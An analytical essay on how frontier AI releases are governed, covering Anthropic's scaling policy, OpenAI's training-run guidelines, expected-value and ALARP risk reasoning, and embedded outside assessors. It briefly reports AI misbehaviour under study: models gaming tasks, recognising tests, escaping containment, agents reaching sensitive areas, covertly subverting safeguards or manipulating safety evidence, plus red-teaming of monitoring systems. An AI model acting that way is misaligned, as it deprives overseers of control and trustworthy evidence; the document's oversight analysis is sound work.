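Anthropic's arrangement is therefore better suited to judging the company's overall level of risk than to stopping a particular launch. A Risk Report covers many models at once, some of which customers may have been using for months. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, but the policy does not require the analysis of a single new model to include a risk-benefit determination. In the telephone company's case, the written argument concerned one agent and one trial, and the head of operations had to accept it before the trial began.

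### Why version 3.0 dropped the fixed safeguards

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. One was that the capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

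Anthropic had also hoped that models approaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly. Finally, it judged that it might be unable to meet the higher safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". Anthropic had not yet defined its higher safety levels and could have done so in a way that made compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

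In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do, but it now only recommends security against theft of model weights by states.

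Williams and Freund also point out that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They note that the old commitments were never quite unconditional, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

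Ambiguous tests are a good reason to replace fixed tests with arguments, but not to drop the commitment to stop when the argument fails, because a company can promise to pause unless it has a convincing safety case. Anthropic dropped that commitment because of competition, a reason that would apply equally to a policy made entirely of numerical thresholds. Version 3.0 recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic does not promise to hold back a model if it cannot make one.

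In one respect, the new policy requires less argument than the old one. Before version 3.0, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and removed the requirement to write an affirmative case, although Williams and Freund observe that Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

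### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic meets the new threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating the research.

For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress it would otherwise see, which it defines as two years of baseline progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold a year. Doubling the rate of progress then means 81-fold growth in a year, because the two years of growth multiply (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, enough that progress would likely accelerate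 further.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This is a point in favour of judgement, which avoids the delay built into OpenAI's indicator of several months' sustained progress.

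The most concrete consequence is that any significantly redacted Risk Report on a model over the threshold must now go to at least one outside reviewer. But the policy applies this requirement to models, while the November statement is about a rate of progress and future models. It is therefore debatable whether a report on current models needs a review, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy.

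Anthropic also has a list of measures planned for this threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security, which it had already launched by April
- complete logs of its critical AI development work, with AI searching them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or models
- systematic assessments of how its models behave, including studies of their inner workings
- internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme do

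The policy recommends much more for the industry. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a state-backed team nor its own most privileged employees could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Since the models may by then be doing much of the safety research, the developer should also consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic treats all this as a goal. It may choose to pause training or hold back a release when it crosses the threshold, but it is obliged to do so only in some scenarios that depend on its competitors.

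### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply the same idea earlier, during training. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

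*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three technical matters that the documentation must cover: training, containment and monitoring. For training, developers should review the data, repair tasks that a model could score well on by cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in them. Containment means securing the closed environments in which the model works, continually testing them by trying to break out, and keeping tamper-proof records of what the model did. For monitoring, the affected run must pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in the allotted time.

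The review procedure is stricter than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leaves the final decision on a release to the chief executive or a designee. Another team member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

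The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews cover both. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run, which makes the assumptions enforceable. In the telephone company example, the trial would stop when someone found a way around the filter, even if nothing had leaked yet.

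According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, OpenAI had begun to apply the recommendations and expected to revise them. It had also announced that day that it was pausing training of its newest models, after a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. The guidelines are thus partly a response to such incidents, and there has been little time to see whether a senior leader will veto a training run because of a dissent report.

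### Confirmation bias, interested authors and elastic standards

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons why it is. The best-known example is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that many people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

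OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible remedy because it gives somebody the job of looking for the opposite conclusion. It works only if that person can safely report an unwelcome one. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they could disagree openly until then, and that the handling of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The circumstances are disputed, and the letter gives one side. But whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees' willingness to write a damaging dissent report depends on what they believe will happen to them if they do.

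David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, also blames its culture more than any missing rule. He thinks rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, requiring another document could make things worse, because the same hurried people would have to write it.

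A related objection is that the company judges its own argument. Anthropic's employees write the Risk Report, and its chief executive accepts it. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic is in effect "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact. They also think the conditions under which external review is required are too narrow.

Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to review such reports, and that it is treating external review as an experiment. METR's October 2026 review of part of a Risk Report shows that at least some outside review is feasible. Within Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were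 right. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create the missing reviewers by committing to work with them. They also suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level. That would require little effort and would put at least one decision beyond the control of the executives who run the company.

The standard itself is also flexible, a weakness that outside reviewers cannot fix. A "strong argument" has no pass mark, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It reworded the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, after deciding that the threshold had been hard to apply. The choice of threats can change too. Version 3.0 removed references to cyber operations without explaining why, and version 3.4 has no threshold for them, although a Risk Report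 may cover threats beyond the required ones.

Defenders can fairly reply that companies can loosen fixed thresholds too, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard just before launching Claude Opus 4. A written argument at least leaves a record of the loosening. Anthropic must report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described and reassess whether certain internal deployments still seem reasonable. Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive for a similar reason. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise to pause that the company would not follow in practice.

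They still worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public commitment to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. Anthropic will attract less attention if it admits to high risk in a Risk Report and justifies deploying anyway. It would also be complying with the policy, as long as its executives believed the benefits were large enough and followed the procedure. The policy requires them to explain that belief but gives no method for comparing a benefit with a risk of catastrophe.

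## The case for weighing expected harm against expected benefit

Anthropic's risk-benefit determination leaves it to executives to compare harms and benefits. Supporters of the third view would make that comparison with explicit estimates. Whoever decides on a release would estimate how likely and how large each harm and benefit is, then pick the option with the best expected result.

One argument for weighing harm against benefit is that refusing to release a system means losing its benefits. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2026 Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not yet open to the public, to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Had Anthropic refused all access, those flaws would probably have gone unfixed for longer, and attackers might have found them another way. A capability threshold does not account for that loss,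 and a safety case need not include it.

The other argument is that a threshold is arbitrary unless it is based on the stakes, which are far higher for a charity that shelters people fleeing violence than for a cinema chain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the related point that frontier developers who set capability thresholds without estimating risk may accept far more risk from one capability than from another.

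### Three outcomes from one calculation

Suppose the telephone company is deciding about the next three months. It puts the benefit of a full release at 10, in units of $100,000, mostly from shorter waits and lower costs. A serious failure, such as someone extracting customers' records in bulk, would cost 200. In a constrained release, the agent could explain a bill but could not read out addresses or payment details. That would bring a benefit of 6 and a quarter of the chance of a serious failure. If $p$ is the chance of failure under full release, the expected values are

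$$V_{\text{full}} = 10 - 200p, \qquad V_{\text{constrained}} = 6 - 50p, \qquad V_{\text{none}} = 0.$$

| Chance of failure, $p$ | Full release | Constrained release | No release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 5.5 | 0 | Deploy |
| 4% | 2 | 4 | 0 | Deploy with constraints |
| 15% | −20 | −1.5 | 0 | Do not deploy |

Full release is better than constrained release when $10 - 200p > 6 - 50p$, which means $p$ is below 4/150, or about 2.7%. Above that, constrained release is the best option until $p$ reaches 12%, after which no release is better. Between 2.7% and 5%, full release is still better than no release, so a company that considered only those two options would release fully and take more risk than it needed to.

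More generally, let $B$ be the benefit of full release, $b$ the benefit of constrained release, $L$ the loss from a failure, and $k$ the share of the failure chance that remains under the constraints. The two cut-offs are

$$p_1 = \frac{B-b}{(1-k)L}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{b}{kL}.$$

If a failure cost ten times as much, as it might for the charity, both cut-offs would fall to a tenth, 0.27% and 1.2%.

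The formulas also help in choosing constraints. Constrained release is the best option for some values of $p$ only if it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the risk ($b/B > k$). The constraint above keeps 60% of the benefit and 25% of the risk. Limiting the agent to a tenth of customers, as the head of operations did, keeps roughly a tenth of each, so by this calculation it is never the best option. Such a trial is justified only if the company learns from it and can stop early.

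### What a run of clean tests can justify

In practice nobody knows $p$. Suppose testers run $n$ trials and see no serious failure. The probability of this is $(1-p)^n$, and setting it equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$, known as the rule of three.

A cautious company might use the bound in place of $p$. With fewer than 25 clean trials, the bound is above 12% and the company does not release. After 100 clean trials, the bound is 3% and the company releases with constraints. After 120, the bound is 2.5% and the company releases without constraints.

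This works only if each trial stands for one whole release period, here three months of realistic use, including use by attackers. Counting single chats as trials would wrongly lead to approval of a full release, because 2,000 clean chats would give a bound of 0.15%. The agent will handle about 120,000 chats in three months, so a 0.15% failure rate would mean 180 failures. To get the bound for the whole period below 2.7%, testers would need about 13.5 million clean chats. The trials also have to be independent, because 100 runs of the same scripts may provide little more evidence than one.

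Using the bound at all is also a problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The baby's chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate. The cautious figure for the test's errors made the illness look less likely. A release review could make a similar mistake by using an upper bound for the new agent's leaks and a plain average for those of the call-centre staff it would replace.

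Winkler and colleagues recommend using the average of all plausible values of $p$, weighted by how probable each one is given the evidence. If every value of $p$ is equally likely before testing, that average after $n$ clean trials is $1/(n+2)$, and 36 clean trials are enough for full release. With another standard starting assumption, 18 are enough. The 95% bound requires 113, so a company that uses it adds a large safety margin to the calculation. That may be wise, especially if other people would bear the loss, but the choice of 95% is a convention, like any pass mark.

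Further testing is worth paying for if the result could change the decision. Suppose the company treats every value of $p$ as equally likely at first and has seen 30 clean trials. The average value of $p$ is then 1/32, or 3.1%, and constrained release is best, with a value of 4.4. There is a 76% chance that ten more trials would all be clean, which would make full release best, with a value of 5.2. If one to four of them failed, the company would keep the constraints, and if more failed, it would not release. The average value of the decision across these outcomes is about 4.8, so the extra trials are worth roughly 0.3, or $30,000. If waiting for them costs more than that, the company should not wait, though it may be able to avoid the wait by running them during a constrained release. After 100 clean trials, ten more would be worth almost nothing, because full release would still be best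 even if one of them failed.

### Bands of tolerable risk

Safety regulators have long used a less mathematical way to reach three outcomes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out three regions of risk in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable. Below a lower limit, it is broadly acceptable. In between, it is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

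HSE names *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* as the key case on what "reasonably practicable" means. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, and held that the risk has to be weighed against the measures needed to remove it. An operator can normally stop adding measures only when their cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to what they would achieve. The UK Ministry of Defence (2013) distinguishes a tolerable risk, which should still be kept under review and reduced further when possible, from an acceptable risk, which society is prepared to take as it is.

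The middle band resembles constrained deployment, but it favours safety more than the expected-value calculation does. If the telephone company's $p$ is 2%, full release is worth 6 and constrained release 5. The constraint would reduce the benefit by 4 and the expected harm by 3, so full release has the higher expected value. Under ALARP the company would probably have to adopt the constraint anyway, since 4 is not grossly out of proportion to 3. If "grossly" meant more than three times, full release would require $p$ to be below about 0.9%, compared with 2.7% under the expected-value calculation. The upper limit is a bigger difference, because in the expected-value calculation a large enough benefit can justify any risk.

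Koessler and colleagues report criticism that ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) is vague and holds back innovation. Risk limits from other industries are also hard to transfer to AI. In the industries and countries the paper cites, the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

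A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues think frontier developers should define such limits but should not yet decide releases by them alone, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. Tests of what a model can do are less uncertain. They therefore suggest using the risk threshold to work out where the capability threshold should be:

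1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, for which harms and over what period.
2. Model the paths by which a capability could lead to those harms.
3. Find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.
4. Make that level the capability threshold, and require safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does much of the second and third steps for one scenario, a lone attacker who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The paper's model combines estimates of how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would spread. If AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, Righetti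 estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without further safeguards. That is about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion, which Righetti judges would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer could test for the ten-point improvement in a controlled trial, but could not test the chance of an epidemic that way.

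Even with a good model, the first step requires awkward choices. A limit on harm within 12 months would exclude harm from a weapon that takes three years to build. Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would count only the increase, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, each company can excuse a reckless release on the grounds that its competitors' models already pose similar risks.

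### Why a risk matrix is a poor substitute

Many organisations already use a risk matrix, the red-amber-green grid behind many severity ratings, to weigh likelihood against harm. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these grids can put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The matrix rates the first fault medium because an ounce is a negligible spill, and the second high because ten pounds is more serious. But the first fault spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, over five times as much as the second.

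The matrix gets this wrong because one frequency category covers both five times an hour and once a week, an 840-fold difference. Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Many AI systems probably fit this pattern. A customer-service agent may make small mistakes all day and expose the whole customer database once in ten years, if ever.

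Multiplying the scores does not help, because they are only ranks. An impact of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as an impact of 2, and could easily be a thousand times as bad. Even a rough range for the rate and the loss, such as one to ten leaks a year at $5,000 to $50,000 each, is more useful for a release decision than a colour rating.

### Catastrophes without data

The calculation works best for failures that happen often enough for us to count them. If a catastrophe has never happened, that is weak evidence that its risk is low. Under the rule of three, it would take 300 years without an epidemic to bring the upper bound on the probability of one down to 1% a year. *Dark Speculation (2025)* adds that for frontier AI, nobody can list all the relevant events, because many possible harms have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined.

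Estimates therefore have to come largely from judgement, which can be far off. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

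In the second survey, the forecasters erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median prediction was that 27% of those with access to language models would complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were the furthest off. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about what the models of late 2026 can do, but it shows that experts can misjudge the link between a test score and practical help, which a risk model depends on.

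Researchers have done more work on cyberattacks, for which there is at least baseline data. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of attack. They estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage, then ran simulations to get a range for the annual loss. In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time increased the risk. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

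*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares expected harm under different release conditions. It starts from a global cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. The added cost of public access exceeds the paper's benchmark of $1 billion, taken from California's law on catastrophic AI risks, even with the lowest baseline. The added cost of internal use is clearly below it. Access for vetted customers would stay within the benchmark only if vetting and monitoring cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

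These figures are much weaker than they look. Anterola and colleagues say that they fitted the baseline for each kind of attack to the $500 billion total and chose the exposure values for each release condition themselves. Their benchmark is also only 0.2% of the baseline, so almost any popular tool of some use to criminals would exceed it. They counted no benefits, not even to defenders. The comparison is a reasonable argument for measuring how well vetting works, but it cannot show that a public release would do more harm than good. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to support any number.

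Two other papers from July 2026 try to account for the downside of withholding a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to obtain a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. Under those assumptions, immediate release raises the attackers' chance of having the capability after one year by 39 percentage points and the defenders' chance by 50. Less capable criminals, who have few other ways to get the capability, may gain more than either. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is best for some inputs, and how often each is best depends strongly on the input ranges Commey chose. Landolt and colleagues find that giving a model to defenders first is the best policy across the range of capabilities they considered, but a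 panel of language models estimated those capabilities.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the other views rely on similar guesses. A developer that sets a capability threshold for biological weapons, or accepts a safety case about them, has also guessed the chance of an epidemic, but without writing the guess down. This is a good reply to the claim that estimates are useless, and Murray and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. It is less convincing as a reason to base the decision on the estimates. Righetti's 90% interval for the expected deaths with AI assistance runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, so a decision-maker could justify nearly any decision by choosing a figure within it.

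### Harms to people who gain nothing

An expected-value calculation adds up harms and benefits without regard to who gets them. Most of the agent's benefit goes to the telephone company and customers who spend less time on hold. A woman hiding from a violent former partner bears much of the risk, and she may never use the agent. If there are enough customers, the total time they save can outweigh the risk to her safety in the calculation.

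Regulators usually deal with this by adding separate limits. The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes balancing safety against the benefits people would otherwise forgo, but also says that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of equity and fairness. The Ministry of Defence's guidance allows stricter criteria for some groups than for trained personnel who work directly with the equipment. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where they could affect schools, hospitals and prisons, and that many regulators cap any one person's risk of death at about 1 in a million per year. The telephone company could similarly bar the agent from the accounts of customers who have asked for extra protection, at very little cost.

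This reply is sensible but concedes a lot. Once a company refuses a release because it would harm one group, whatever the overall balance of harm and benefit, the calculation only helps it choose among the options that the limits allow. Separate limits are also harder to apply to frontier models, because the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic could be anywhere and the developer has no list of accounts to exclude.

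### Numbers chosen to fit

After 100 clean trials, the telephone company's cautious rule leads to a constrained release. An executive who prefers a full release could get one just by lowering the estimated loss from 200 to 175, and nobody could show that 175 is wrong. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold makes it harder to argue after the fact that a high risk is acceptable, but gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

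They suggest bringing in more assessors, including outsiders, and having different people estimate different steps, so that no one person controls the total. The company can also set its figures for losses and benefits before testing, for the same reason it would set a pass mark in advance. Righetti published the model as an online calculator and asked six experts and five skilled forecasters to review the report and give their own estimates. Their median estimate for the annual chance of an epidemic with AI assistance was 0.6%, somewhat below Righetti's 1.0%. This rough agreement is reassuring, though the reviewers may have anchored on Righetti's figures.

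It also helps to report the value at which the decision would change. With a 3% chance of failure, full release is right if the loss is below about 178 ($17.8 million), and constrained release is right if it is above. The head of operations and the risk staff can then argue about whether a bulk theft of records could cost more than that, which is much easier than estimating its exact cost. If it plausibly could, the case for constraints does not depend on whose estimate they use.

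Someone still has to decide how much an address, a life or a month's delay is worth. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, and note that companies now make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers write down their risk acceptance criteria in advance, but largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

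## The case for outside reviewers and regulators with power to block

People who want outsiders to be able to block a release argue that those who decide on it may not be the ones it harms. For example, the telephone company decides how much weight to give to keeping an address private, but the woman whose address leaks is harmed. A developer that gets much of the gain but bears only part of the harm will accept some risks that are bad on balance, even if it estimates them honestly.

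The telephone company's calculation shows how large the effect can be. If a serious failure still costs 200 in total but the company pays only a quarter of that, through fines and lost customers, the company counts a loss of 50. It then prefers a full release until the chance of failure reaches 10.7%, compared with 2.7% when everyone's gains and losses are counted. It prefers some kind of release until the chance reaches 48%, compared with 12%. At 15%, the company would choose the constrained release, which is worth about 4.1 to the company and −1.5 overall.

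More generally, if the company gets a share $\beta$ of the benefits and bears a share $\sigma$ of the losses, both cut-offs are multiplied by $\beta/\sigma$, so the case for an outside veto depends on that ratio. If customers get half the benefit, through shorter waits, the ratio falls from 4 to 2 and the cut-offs fall to 5.3% and 24%. A company with a ratio below 1 would be too cautious, and an outside veto could only make that worse. For frontier models the ratio is probably well above 1 for the worst harms, because an epidemic would hurt people everywhere and no company could pay for it. Making developers liable, the obvious alternative, would raise $\sigma$, but only to a limited extent, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

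An outside veto could also ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause, because a regulator can apply the same rule to every company, at least within its own borders.

Other industries have accepted this kind of control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that US slaughterhouses may not process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, and that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant. The standards those inspectors apply are much better established than any for frontier AI.

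### What outsiders can do now

As of December 2026, outsiders' powers range from commenting to ordering a model off the market.

| What outsiders can do | Example | What a bad finding leads to | Who decides on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Tests and reviews that developers commission | Nothing automatic | The developer |
| See inside | OpenAI's embedded assessments | A report, and possibly a complaint to a board committee | The developer |
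| Require a process | California's and New York's laws on frontier models | A fine for skipping or breaking the process | The developer |
| Grant an exception | US rules for federal agencies' own AI | The agency stops using the system, unless an official waives the rule | The agency |
| Stop a release | The EU's AI Act | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The developer, then the Commission |

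Most outside testing of frontier models is still only advisory. OpenAI says its outside testers' input helps inform deployment decisions, but no test result obliges it to change one. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers may comment only after the executives have decided.

The US government has so far encouraged outside review without requiring it. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026)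 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In August the government also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded assessor works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved.

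In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host outside evaluators permanently, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training rewards models for subverting safeguards and whether they have tried to do so during internal use.
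- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get raw records of the models' reasoning, transcripts from earlier tests, safety case documents and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it and approves which Transluce employees take part. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

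If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce gives the committee its full findings and publishes a report over which it has editorial control, though OpenAI has the right to request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may say whether redactions affected its conclusions, but may not publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap for release decisions because a model awaiting its first release is internal-only, so Transluce could report an alarming finding about it to the committee but not to the public.

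Apollo's terms also limit what it can publish. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but much less so for a finding that a safety claim was wrong.

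None of the terms Transluce lists allows it to stop or delay a release, and Apollo's work also ends in reports. Either organization can at most alarm the public or persuade directors, who can reverse a release decision.

The access has also disappointed some researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a launch would probably hesitate to make contact. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors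 can ask to speak to more people. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Mowshowitz is glad the pilot is happening and thinks OpenAI picked well, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That seems right. Goodfire may make the models safer, but OpenAI's researchers could hire a consultant for the same purpose, and the consultant would not be a check on the company.

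Charnock and colleagues go much further, recommending continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a route to the board for serious or unresolved concerns. As the practice matures, they would let assessors take the worst cases to a government body if the company's governance has failed. That would give an assessor's findings much more force, provided the government body could act on them.

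### State laws that require a process

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law counts a developer as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must explain how the company takes its risk assessments and safeguards into account when it decides to deploy a model. Before or when it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of any role outside evaluators played. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

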